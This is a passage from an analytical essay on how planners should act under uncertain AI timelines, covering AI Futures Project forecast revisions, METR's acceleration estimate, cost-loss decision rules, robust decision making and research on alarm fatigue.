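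Historians disagree about how much harm the Ten-Year Rule did. In *Grand Strategy*, a volume of the British official history, Gibbs says that plans from the 1920s were still incomplete in 1933 because of the rule, a shortage of money and the foreign policy of the time. He dates the start of rearmament designed for the 1930s to early 1936, four years after ministers dropped the rule, so it was not the only obstacle. Bell (2010), in *Winston Churchill and the Ten-Year Rule*, considers the rule's effect minimal.

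Even if Bell is right, the reasoning was bad because the rule renewed automatically, not because of the horizon's length. Ten years of peace was a reasonable guess in 1919. Without automatic renewal, somebody would have had to propose another ten years in 1929 and defend the idea to colleagues.

### Evidence that brings the date closer

All the arithmetic so far assumes that planners learn only whether the event has happened. People who follow AI also see how fast it is improving, and this can raise their estimate of the hazard by more than a year without the event lowers it.

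Evidence of this kind moved the AI Futures Project's forecasts repeatedly between April 2025 and November 2026. They cover three milestones, which are easy to mix up:

- **Automated coder:** an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software.
- **Superhuman AI researcher:** a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones.
- **Expert-level AI:** AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

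| Milestone | Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level AI | April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Expert-level AI | January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| Expert-level AI | April 2026 | about 1.5 years earlier | about 1.5 years earlier |
| Automated coder | January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| Automated coder | April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
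| Automated coder | August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | November 2026 | during 2027 | during 2027 |

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts for expert-level AI both moved later between April 2025 and January 2026, by too much to be explained only by its failure to arrive in those nine months. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo had concluded that events were running somewhat slower than the *AI 2027* scenario. Lifland had corrected errors in an earlier forecasting model, seen evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down, and then taken account of early results from a new forecasting model.

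By April 2026 the evidence pointed the other way. Kokotajlo and colleagues had estimated that the length of software tasks AI could complete was doubling every five and a half months. Kokotajlo cut his estimate to four months and Lifland cut his to four and a half. Kokotajlo had also thought an automated coder would need to handle tasks that take a person three years, but he reduced this to one year because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

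In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers at AI companies were working twice as fast as they would without AI, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of twenty times. He thought the gain, meaning the speed-up minus one, was doubling every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. His overall forecast, which also drew on other methods, was earlier. Lifland's overall forecast had an 80% interval from June 2027 to October 2070.

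The biggest change came less than three months later, and the biggest reason for it was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives their main result, which is that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

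METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's own help with the research. The estimate is less certain than the interval suggests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and drops to 1.4 if METR includes other companies' models. Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders can't check the rest, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

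Lifland and colleagues took METR's figures to mean that AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. (Progress had sped up by 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7.) In August, even Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive of theirs, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. So they kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's figure, and among those the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. They got later dates when they also required a smaller speed-up in May 2026, and simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

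The planner with two hazards does much the same thing when a quiet year passes. He lowers the probability of the fast possibilities because they fit a quiet year badly. The hazard went up after METR's figure because the slow possibilities were the ones that fit that evidence badly.

All the forecasters then expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, and they gave expert-level AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. In early 2026, Kokotajlo had given expert-level AI only a 28% chance of arriving by January 2029. The new forecast gave a higher probability to a date a year earlier, whereas a planner who always assumes AI is two years away can only move the date later.

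A forecast can pass that test and still be wrong. Since April 2025, Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved later three times in a row, then earlier three times. A forecaster who reacts too weakly to each piece of evidence will produce runs like these, because each change makes only part of the needed correction. Six changes are too few to distinguish underreaction from chance, or from a real slowdown in AI progress followed by a real acceleration.

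### Objections to the 2027 forecasts

Mowshowitz thinks the forecasters moved in the right direction but too late. He asks what anyone had expected METR to find inside Anthropic, given what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said about their own progress. This is another form of the rule about fixed dates, since people who could roughly guess the assessment's findings should have changed their forecasts before it came out.

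He also worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028, assuming AI companies do not slow down. He notes that when growth is exponential, a small error in the rate of acceleration can change the predicted date a lot.

The economist Karthik Tadepalli, who at first largely accepted METR's findings, now objects that METR studied only whether AI speeds up AI research (*I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, 2026). Many people with longer timelines accept that it might, but doubt that an AI good at AI research would soon be good at everything else, because it would still need data from other fields. Mowshowitz, however, expects automated researchers to build expert-level AI quickly. METR's evidence can't settle this disagreement, so the 35% to 65% figure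 rests partly on an assumption that METR did not test.

Tadepalli also doubts that AI's help explains most of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models, but not in that used for experiments. He argues that a company would naturally give its researchers more computing power for experiments if they had become more productive. In a model by Greenblatt, experimental computing power that grew at twice its usual level would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast.

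His other main doubt is how much faster the researchers themselves would have to be. Cotra (2026) works this out in steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but is not involved in this assessment.

1. Progress comes from better methods and from more training compute. If better methods alone have doubled its pace, researchers must be finding them two to three times as fast.
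2. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour has sped up, labour has to speed up by the square of that number, or four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the figure today might be about ten.

Anthropic staff put it at about twelve in informal polls, which Cotra considers a surprisingly close match. Tadepalli finds such numbers unbelievable. By his calculation, even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, they typically answered that they would give up 40% of their colleagues to avoid going back to an older model, GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts this to a speed-up of about 1.3 times, which would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

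The OpenAI survey is useful evidence, but it covers another company's staff and compares new AI with older AI rather than with no AI. Tadepalli expects the true effect to be larger. If both his explanations hold, together they give a factor of about 1.4 (1.24 times 1.12), which is below METR's main estimate but equal to the one that includes other companies' models. So his argument is strongest if METR's lower figure is right.

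He notes that Google DeepMind has caught up with its rivals in public models, which is surprising if better internal AI gives a company a decisive lead, though he allows that DeepMind may still be behind internally. He also calls people's updates "suspiciously asymmetric". If forecasters do respond more strongly to signs of speed than to signs of delay, their probabilities for any fixed date will tend to drift upwards. The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved later for most of 2025, so the criticism doesn't fit its whole record.

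If no superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, that would help to settle the argument, though less than either side might hope. Suppose a reader finds two views equally believable, one that gives such a system a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 and one that gives it 10%. The reader's belief in the faster view should fall from 50% to 31% if the year passes without one, and rise to 86% if one arrives. If companies or governments deliberately slow development in 2027, the reader will learn very little from a year without one, because both forecasts were conditional on no such slowdown.

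## Turning a probability distribution into decisions

A planner who sees a 50% chance of advanced AI in 2027 still has to decide what to fund in January. Similarly, a road department that sees a 30% chance of ice in the forecast must decide whether to grit the roads tonight. Meteorologists developed a method for such decisions about a century ago. It also works for AI, as long as planners allow for actions that take years to have any effect.

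### When protection pays

Suppose that gritting the roads costs *C*, and that ice on ungritted roads causes a loss of *L*. A department that grits pays *C* whatever the weather. One that doesn't grit loses *L* if ice forms and nothing if it doesn't, which averages *pL* when the probability of ice is *p*. Gritting is cheaper on average if *pL* is more than *C*, so the department should

**protect when *p* > *C* / *L***

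The fraction *C*/*L* is the cost-loss ratio, the lowest probability at which a protective step is worth its cost. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces this model to the Swedish meteorologist Anders Ångström in 1922. Allan Murphy, an American meteorologist, developed it in the 1960s and 1970s. Researchers have since estimated the ratio for some real decisions: 0.125 for gritting roads in winter, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel onto aircraft, and 0.03 for drying raisins. A raisin grower should therefore protect the fruit even when the chance of bad weather is as low as 3%.

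People have different ratios, so they need probabilities rather than a yes-or-no forecast. Richardson compared the two kinds of forecast for rain five days ahead. The yes-or-no forecast was useless to anyone with a ratio below 0.2 or above 0.6, whereas the probabilities helped a much wider range of people, because each could act at their own threshold. "AI will arrive in 2027" has the same weakness, because a listener can't tell whether it means 30% or 90%, and some actions are worth taking at 90% but not at 30%.

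Someone who knows only how often a hazard strikes has the same information every day, so the best policy is to protect either every day or never. In *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, Stephenson (2025) gives an example where a hazard strikes on one day in thirty and a day's protection costs a tenth of the loss. Over a thirty-day month, never protecting costs one full loss on average, and always protecting costs three. Perfect forecasts would cut the average cost to a tenth of one loss.

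For quick measures, the rolling short-horizon assumption amounts to always protecting. If the average wait is always two years, the chance of arrival is 39% every year, so the planner buys every quick measure with a ratio below 0.39 each year, regardless of what has happened in the meantime. This is the best policy if the true yearly chance stays above the ratio. It is also the best policy for very cheap protection. A measure that costs a thousandth of the loss it averts is worth buying if the yearly chance is above 0.1%, and even Ord's broad distribution puts the chance of transformative AI at about 3% a year over the next three years. When the ratio is higher than the true chance, as in Stephenson's example, always protecting wastes money. It may also weaken people's response to later warnings, an effect that the basic model leaves out.

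### From the forecast to the choice

A planner with a distribution for AI can go through five steps:

1. Define the event that each action protects against.
2. List the possible actions, with the cost, lead time and benefit of each.
3. Find the probability that matters to each action.
4. Compare what each action is worth with what it costs.
5. Set a date for doing all this again.

The event in step 1 may differ from one action to the next. Mowshowitz notes that by "timelines" people may mean the time until an AI system has some capability, until it affects the physical world, until humans can no longer change the outcome, or until everyone is dead. Sarma and colleagues recommend matching policies to events. Security rules should respond to what AI systems can demonstrably do, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even if nobody is selling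 it. Help for displaced workers can wait until jobs start to disappear, although governments need years to build the systems that would deliver it. A single date for "AGI" would be wrong for at least one of these policies.

The benefit in step 2 can depend on when AI arrives, and can even be negative. Ord's example in the Forethought essay is US restrictions on chip exports to China. They may help the United States if transformative AI arrives soon. But by 2035 China would have had thirteen years to build its own chip industry in response, and might have overtaken the United States. Ord says the White House considered this danger when drafting the restrictions, but was focused on shorter timelines.

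The probability to use in step 3 depends on lead time. For a measure that works at once and lasts a year, use the chance that AI arrives this year, and for a project that takes five years, the chance that it arrives after those five years. For step 5, Kokotajlo and colleagues tentatively plan to update their forecasts every quarter. A planner who reviewed decisions only once every few years would have missed several large changes in 2026 alone.

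### A worked example

In a simple example, an emergency measure, such as updating the instructions at hospitals, costs 10 a year and averts a loss of 100 if advanced AI arrives that year. Its cost-loss ratio is 0.1, so it is worth its cost when the chance of arrival that year is above 10%. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) works through a weather example with the same ratio.

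An institution, such as a school for safety inspectors, has a one-time cost of 20 and takes five years to build. If advanced AI arrives after that, the institution averts a loss of 60, on top of anything the emergency measure averts. It is worth building if the chance of arrival after five years is above 20/60, or one third. The possibility that advanced AI never arrives doesn't count toward that chance, because the money would then be wasted. To keep the example simple, the institution has no running costs, and a loss in 2040 matters as much as a loss today.

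These figures show what the foundation official loses by never funding her school. If she takes the two years literally, the school is worth nothing to her. If she treats two years as the average wait, the school has an 8% chance of being ready in time and is worth about 5, still far below its cost of 20. She gets the same result every January. If AI arrives in 2036, she will have paid 110 for eleven years of emergency measures and averted a loss of 100. Spending another 20 on the school in 2026 would have averted a further loss of 60.

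Kokotajlo's distribution from early 2026, which Ord divides by US presidential term, gives a different answer. The yearly chances below come from spreading each term's hazard evenly over its years.

| Period | Chance that AI arrives then | Yearly chance, if it has not come before | Yearly worth of the emergency measure, which costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current term (to January 2029) | 28% | about 10% | 10 |
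| Next term | 35% | about 15% | 15 |
| The term after that | 13% | about 10% | 10 |
| Later or never | 24% | – | – |

The emergency measure roughly breaks even in the current term, is clearly worth buying in the next, and roughly breaks even again in the one after. A planner who bought it every year until 2037 would lose almost nothing. So for this measure, the rolling assumption leads to a sensible policy, even though its probabilities are wrong.

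An institution founded in January 2026 would open in January 2031, halfway through the next term. About half of that term's 35% falls after the opening, as do the 13% for the following term and most of the last 24%, for a total of about 50%. The institution is therefore worth 30 and costs 20. Its value would still exceed its cost if only 3 of the last 24 percentage points represented late arrival and the rest represented no arrival at all. A planner with money for only one project in 2026 should choose the institution, because it averts 1.5 for each unit spent, compared with 1 for the emergency measure.

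Ord warns against planning only for the most likely term. The next term has the highest probability, but on these figures AI is almost twice as likely to arrive at some other time or not at all. A planner who ignored the other terms would have no protection if AI came early and would miss the chance to use the extra time if it came late.

### How much a long project loses

Ord uses the same reasoning to decide whether to write a book. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real impact, including the time to plan it, find a publisher, write it, get it published and wait for it to influence people. He sees about a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI will come within five years, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would have if he were sure he had enough time.

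A five-year project, such as the book, keeps about half of its value under Kokotajlo's early-2026 distribution, but only 8% under the rolling assumption that the average wait is always two years. To beat a project that gives results immediately, the book would have to be worth 1.25 times as much on Ord's figures, twice as much on Kokotajlo's and 12 times as much under the rolling assumption. Ord says that people's best option is often several times better than their second best, so many long projects could still be the best choice on Ord's or Kokotajlo's figures, but few would be under the rolling assumption.

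Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will remain their best option about half the time once they allow for AI timelines. The present neglect of AI safety is another reason to favour quick work, and he thinks it is sometimes a stronger reason than the risk of finishing too late.

Ord's own long projects turned out well. In 2009 he and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income, and more than 10,000 people have joined. He also mentions AI governance, a field that Allan Dafoe was trying to found about ten years ago and that now employs hundreds of people. Ord chose these examples after they had succeeded, so they show how much a long project can achieve but are weak evidence of how often long projects succeed.

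### The same choice in January 2027

The planner might decide differently about the institution after adopting the November forecast by Lifland and colleagues, which puts the chance of expert-level AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. An institution founded in January 2027 would open in January 2032. The table shows how much of the remaining probability has to fall after 2031 for the institution to be worth founding.

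| Chance of arrival in 2027 | Worth of the emergency measure, which costs 10 | Share of the remaining probability that must fall after 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 35 | 51% |
| 50% | 50 | 67% |
| 65% | 65 | 95% |

The emergency measure is worth much more than it costs in every row, so a planner considering only that measure doesn't need to choose between the 35% and 65% estimates. The institution is a harder case. Suppose the planner gives AI a 50% chance of arriving in 2027, 25% from 2028 to 2031, 20% later and 5% never. The institution is then worth 12 and costs 20, so she shouldn't found it. In this particular January, she makes the same choice as the planner who always assumes that AI is two years away.

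If 2027 passes without advanced AI, she has to recalculate. An institution founded in January 2028 would open in January 2033. Suppose that 18 of her original 20 points for late arrival fall after that date. The 50 points she gave to 2027 no longer count, which leaves 50, so the probability that advanced AI arrives after the institution opens is now 18 out of 50, or 36%. The institution is then worth almost 22, and she should found it. A year without advanced AI should also make her doubt the faster forecasts, which strengthens the case for the institution.

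A deliberate slowdown could change the answer even sooner. Suppose the planner thinks there is a 30% chance that companies or governments will slow AI development substantially, and that AI would then have an 80% chance of arriving after 2031. Her overall probability that AI arrives after 2031 rises from 20% to 38%, and the institution is worth founding in January 2027 after all. Anyone who uses a forecast that assumes no slowdown therefore has to estimate the chance of one separately. In this example, a slowdown probability of about 22% is enough to make the institution worth founding.

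### Steps that someone might regret

The costs and benefits of real policies are rarely so clear. In *Import AI 405*, a newsletter issue from March 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark sorts policies more roughly. He had come to believe that powerful AI would probably arrive during the current presidential term, but he worried about recommending policies that made sense only if he was right.

He had so far recommended what he calls "no regret" actions, which would help whether powerful AI arrived in 2030, 2035 or 2040. They included independent testing of AI systems, better government monitoring of AI's effects on the economy, investment in chip factories and electricity, and better security at AI companies. But he thought these would almost certainly not be enough if powerful AI arrived in late 2026 or 2027. In that case, people might need to take actions that they would regret if AI took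 longer:

- **Extreme security at AI companies.** This would make theft harder, but it would also make working there very unpleasant and slow technological progress. Companies might eventually abandon it as too burdensome.
- **Compulsory testing by outsiders before a model's release.** This would slow development and could provoke a political backlash. Clark saw a preview in the 2024 fight over SB 1047, a proposed California law on AI safety.
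- **Dramatic public warnings about particular misuses.** These might persuade politicians to act. If the misuses didn't happen, people might ignore later warnings, and the publicity might also give someone the idea.

A no-regret action has such a low cost-loss ratio that it is worth taking under any credible distribution, while a regretful action is worth taking only if the probability of early arrival is high. Suppose compulsory testing costs 30 a year and averts a loss of 100 if AI arrives that year. Testing is worth the cost if the yearly chance of arrival is 50%, but not if it is 10%. Someone who opposed testing in early 2026 and supported it after the November forecasts could have been right both times. They would still have an even chance of regretting their support at the end of 2027, because AI might not have arrived.

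Clark's categories depend on how far an action goes and who is judging it. Security appears on both of his lists, as a no-regret action in moderation and a regretful one in the extreme. Building more chip factories and power stations may make AI arrive sooner, which someone who wants more time to prepare would regret.

Sarma and colleagues make a similar distinction. Whenever advanced AI might arrive, they want governments to invest in technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems, ways to track progress and forums for international cooperation. They treat strict near-term safety requirements as a bet on short timelines. Premature rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, and can discourage research without anyone ever knowing what was lost. Planners can easily overlook these losses because they are spread out and hard to see.

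### Where the arithmetic can mislead

The cost-loss rule works only if the probabilities are reliable, meaning that events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Weather forecasters can check this against thousands of past forecasts and correct for any bias. Nobody can do this for advanced AI, which will arrive at most once. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier predictions that had already failed. Forecasts about the next year or two are easier to check, but someone who is good at them may still be bad at predicting distant events. In one test of these short-term forecasts, from 2021 to 2023, both AI experts and people with excellent general forecasting records underestimated AI's progress.

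The model also assumes that the event either happens or doesn't on a given day, as with ice on a road. AI may do its damage gradually over several years, and different kinds of damage may begin at different times. A system that outperforms people in 80% of fields could be very close to human-level AI or very far from it, depending on what the other 20% involves. So the planner may not know in which year to take the emergency measure to avert the loss of 100, or whether taking it in a single year would be enough.

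Plans for advanced AI can affect when it arrives. Optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up development, while a government that takes an early date seriously may slow it down. Sarma and colleagues therefore want forecasters to estimate how the date would change under different policies. A minister who knows only that an event has a 20% chance of happening can't tell whether a particular policy would make it less likely.

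Extreme losses cause a different problem, because almost any precaution passes the test if the catastrophe is large enough. If the emergency measure averted a loss of a million instead of 100, it would be worth taking at a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000. Sarma and colleagues warn that people could use this argument to justify almost any amount of spending. The argument doesn't favour short timelines in particular, because the institution would pass as easily if it averted a loss of 600,000. When every action passes, the planner has to rank them by how much loss each unit of spending averts.

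Averages are also a doubtful guide to an event that happens only once. A road department can accept a few bad nights because its losses average out over hundreds of nights. Stephenson shows that people who mainly want to avoid very large losses should accept more false alarms. In his example, average total losses over a month are lowest when the warning system gives false alarms on 8% of the days without the hazard, but the best rate for limiting losses in the worst months is 23%. A planner who worries most about catastrophe can therefore reasonably act below the 10% threshold, but has to choose how far below, because the cost-loss ratio doesn't determine it.

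False precision in the probabilities matters less than it might seem. On Kokotajlo's early-2026 figures, the emergency measure is so close to its threshold that a change of one percentage point could reverse the decision. But its expected benefit would then differ from its cost by only about 1, so a wrong choice would lose little on average. The guesses about costs and benefits can matter more. If the institution averted 40 instead of 60, it would need a 50% chance of late arrival instead of 33% to be worthwhile, and few planners could confidently say which figure was right.

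### Choosing without agreeing on the probabilities

Robust decision making, which researchers at RAND developed about twenty-five years ago, starts with plans instead of probabilities. Its users test each plan in many possible futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, and try to improve it. They want a plan that does reasonably well in most of those futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes the aim as better decisions rather than better predictions.

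*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes an early application to climate policy. Researchers compared a carbon tax, subsidies for clean technology and a combination of the two across 1,611 simulated futures. In each future they measured a policy's regret, which is how much worse it did than the best policy for that future. The combination was better than the tax alone whenever the chance of severe climate damage and the chance that markets would behave differently from standard economic theory were both moderate or large, so the researchers didn't have to agree on the exact chance of severe damage.

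The same method works for the emergency measure and the institution. The table uses three views of when AI will arrive and treats them as forecasts of the same event, although their definitions differ somewhat. The slow view is roughly Ord's, with a 3% chance that AI arrives in the next year and a 75% chance that it takes more than five years. The middle view is roughly Kokotajlo's from early 2026 and puts these chances at 10% and 50%. The fast view is the example for January 2027 and puts them at 50% and 20%. Each cell gives the plan's expected benefit minus its cost, with the regret in brackets.

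| Plan | Slow view | Middle view | Fast view | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 (25) | 0 (10) | 0 (40) | 40 |
| Emergency measure only | −7 (32) | 0 (10) | 40 (0) | 32 |
| Institution only | 25 (0) | 10 (0) | −8 (48) | 48 |
| Both | 18 (7) | 10 (0) | 32 (8) | 8 |

Doing both is never much worse than the best plan, so people who hold these three views could agree to it without agreeing about the date. It also comes closest to passing Mowshowitz's test that a plan should work if AI arrives in 2027 and have a fallback if it doesn't. The emergency measure alone leaves nothing in place if AI arrives late, unless somebody keeps renewing it, and the institution alone does nothing in 2027. Real plans may not pass as easily, since Mowshowitz says he has not seen any that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027.

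Sarma and colleagues recommend similar principles. They advise governments to take the general move towards earlier forecasts seriously, stop waiting for experts to agree, favour investments that help in many scenarios, and time each policy by the kind of evidence that matters to it. They admit that many of their proposed preparations would not be ready in time if the shortest forecasts are right, so they want governments to start at once with whatever they can do quickly.

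Mogensen and Thorstad question whether robust decision making avoids probabilities. If a planner prefers the plan that succeeds in the most futures, she may in effect be treating every future as equally likely, though they think this objection may have an answer. They also ask why a planner should settle for a plan that is good enough in many futures instead of the one that does best overall. Finally, they point out that nobody has yet been able to check the method's results over the long periods for which people recommend it.

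The philosopher John Broome gives the opposite advice, to make one's best guess at the probabilities and choose the plan with the highest expected value. But the best plan under one guess could be disastrous under another that fits the evidence equally well. In the table, someone sure of the middle view would see no benefit in adding the emergency measure to the institution, but leaving it out would mean an expected loss of 40 if the fast view were right.

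But a planner who ignores probabilities can also end up never starting the long project. If she can afford only one of the two, the emergency measure has the smaller worst regret, 32 against 48. If she chooses by worst regret and keeps the same three views on her list, she will buy the emergency measure every year and never found the institution, even though she has never assumed that AI is close. If she instead starts by giving the three views equal probability, the emergency measure has a slightly higher average benefit in the first year, 11 against 9. After one year without advanced AI, the probability she gives the fast view should fall from a third to about a fifth. Even if nothing else in the table changed, the institution would then have the higher average benefit, about 12 against 6.

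## Alarm fatigue and the Doomsday Clock

The cost-loss rule assumes that everyone who receives a warning acts on it. But people pay less attention to alarms and respond to them less when they are frequent or constant, an effect known as alarm fatigue. A warning every year that advanced AI is two years away is a constant alarm, so it matters how quickly people tire of alarms and whether anything can slow this.

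### Why people stop responding

People can get used to a noise. One intensive-care nurse quoted in *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* compared this to building up a tolerance. Another admitted that if the same alarm kept sounding for a patient who had been there for several days, they would silence it without checking.

People can also reasonably conclude that the next alarm is probably false. Suppose a woman moves to a town with a flood siren and is as unsure about it as if she had heard one real alarm and one false one. She gives the next alarm a 1 in 2 chance of being real. After three false alarms she should give it 1 in 5, and after nine, 1 in 11. If leaving home is a tenth as bad for her as staying through a real flood, she should stay home when the siren next sounds after the ninth false alarm. Something like this may have happened in Carnation,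 Washington, where a siren that warns of dam failure has repeatedly gone off by mistake. A resident told Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, although she thought waiting was probably the wrong decision.

Each response also takes time, money or patience. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites research in which intensive-care nurses faced an average of 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day, and 86% to 99.5% of patient-monitor alarms were false. Responding to 400 alarms at half a minute each would take more than three hours.

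These causes need different remedies. If people have come to think that an alarm is less likely to be real, an explanation may reverse that. Mackie (2023), in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, a briefing from University College London, says that people usually respond just as well to the next warning if they understand why the last one was false. An explanation helps much less when a nurse no longer notices the sound or has no time to answer it.

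### Air raids, tornadoes and hurricanes

People can tire even of accurate alarms. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Ukrainian government helped develop a phone app that warned of air raids. *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine* (Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak, 2023) used location data from 17 million mobile devices to track how people moved in the minutes after more than 3,000 alerts. People moved quickly at first, but between July and September their response was considerably weaker.

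The researchers checked whether people were sheltering in other ways. The phones' altitude readings also showed less movement underground, which counts against a switch from public shelters to basements. The response faded just as much among people who were away from home, which counts against the possibility that people were staying indoors behind two walls, as the government advised. It faded at least as much where fewer of the recent alerts had been false, and somewhat more where people had spent more of the previous three weeks under alert. This suggests fatigue rather than a loss of belief in the alerts.

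The researchers estimate that responding to alerts prevented casualties equal to 35% to 45% of those recorded, and that people could have avoided a further 8% to 15% of the recorded casualties by responding as strongly as they had at the start. These figures depend on an estimated link between movement and casualties, so they are less certain than the decline in response. The response was about 50% stronger on days when the government had publicised specific, credible intelligence about an attack, so tired people could still react when given a new reason.

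The evidence on tornadoes is more mixed. About three quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning that no tornado touches down in the warned area during the warning. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) used casualties from 1986 to 2004 to compare areas of the United States by their false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that are false. After they allowed for other differences between tornadoes, a one-standard-deviation increase in an area's ratio (roughly a typical difference between areas) went with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. This is a large effect, but casualty records don't show whether people had ignored the warnings.

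In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues surveyed residents within a month of severe weather about what they had done when the warning came. The odds that a resident had taken any protective action were about 2% lower for each additional percentage point in the county's false-alarm ratio. Yet residents hardly seemed to notice the false alarms. Almost two thirds rated their frequency at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although most areas had a ratio above 50%. A person's own rating also did not predict what they did. Trainor and colleagues urge caution about their result, partly because nobody can yet explain how a ratio that people misjudge would change their behaviour.

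In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States and found that the actual false-alarm ratio for tornado warnings in a person's county did not predict whether that person took protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to act, perhaps because people who always take shelter are more likely to notice when no tornado comes.

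The difference may partly be due to where Lim and colleagues ran their survey. The average false alarm ratio in their respondents' counties was about 87%, and about 30% of respondents lived in counties where every tornado warning in the past five years had been false. If false alarms do most of their harm as the ratio rises from, say, 40% to 70%, a survey in these counties would probably not detect that harm.

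False alarms seem to have put few of the South Carolina residents surveyed in 1996 off evacuating for hurricanes, even though evacuating disrupts people's lives far more than a few minutes in a basement. That year the state's governor ordered almost identical evacuations of the coast for Hurricanes Bertha and Fran, and both storms came ashore in North Carolina instead. *Crying Wolf* (Dow 1998) describes a survey that Dow and Susan Cutter carried out at shop entrances less than two weeks after Fran. Of the residents they interviewed, 42% had left for Bertha and 60% for Fran, and about three quarters had made the same choice both times. Among those who said they would not leave for another hurricane, only a few blamed false alarms, and most thought their homes were safe.

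Dow concluded that crying wolf had played only a minor role. Her survey can't rule out a larger one, because Fran was the stronger storm, and more people might have left for it if Bertha had not been a false alarm. Residents could also see on television that both storms were real and had hit the next state, which is the kind of explanation Mackie recommends. Residents still took hurricanes seriously, but many had stopped relying on officials to tell them when to leave. When asked which source was most reliable, 15% to 18% named the Weather Channel and only 6% to 8% the governor's office.

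Where researchers find that false alarms have an effect, most people still respond to later warnings, though in smaller numbers or less strongly. The fable in which nobody comes when the wolf arrives is therefore a poor guide to real behaviour.

### What nurses say and what they do

Hospitals are a harder test because the alarms go off all day. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm from the monitors of 461 intensive-care patients. Nurse scientists checked 12,671 arrhythmia alarms by hand and judged about 89% of them false. US regulators and the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, have attributed deaths to alarm fatigue, and in 2014 the commission made safer alarm systems a national goal.

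Nurses report being tired of alarms. In *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units*, nurses who said that fewer than 30% of their alarms needed no action scored an average of 27.6 on a fatigue questionnaire, while those who put the figure above 70% averaged 35.4. But the nurses estimated these percentages themselves, and a tired nurse may overestimate how many alarms are useless.

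Measured response times are more encouraging. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 396,011 alarms at three Swedish emergency departments, the two busier of which had an alarm every 30 seconds on average. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a high-severity alarm and 132 seconds to confirm a low-severity one. Responses to high-severity alarms slowed by one second for every 128 additional alarms an hour, while responses to low-severity alarms slowed by one second for about every 5. Staff can confirm an alarm just by pressing a button, so these times don't prove that patients got help, but they suggest that staff can stay attentive to the most severe alarms if the system marks which ones they are.

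### Fewer warnings, or warnings with odds

A forecaster can reduce false alarms by waiting for stronger evidence before issuing a warning, but will then miss more real events. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) reports a laboratory test of this trade-off at the University of Washington. The experiment later appeared in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015).

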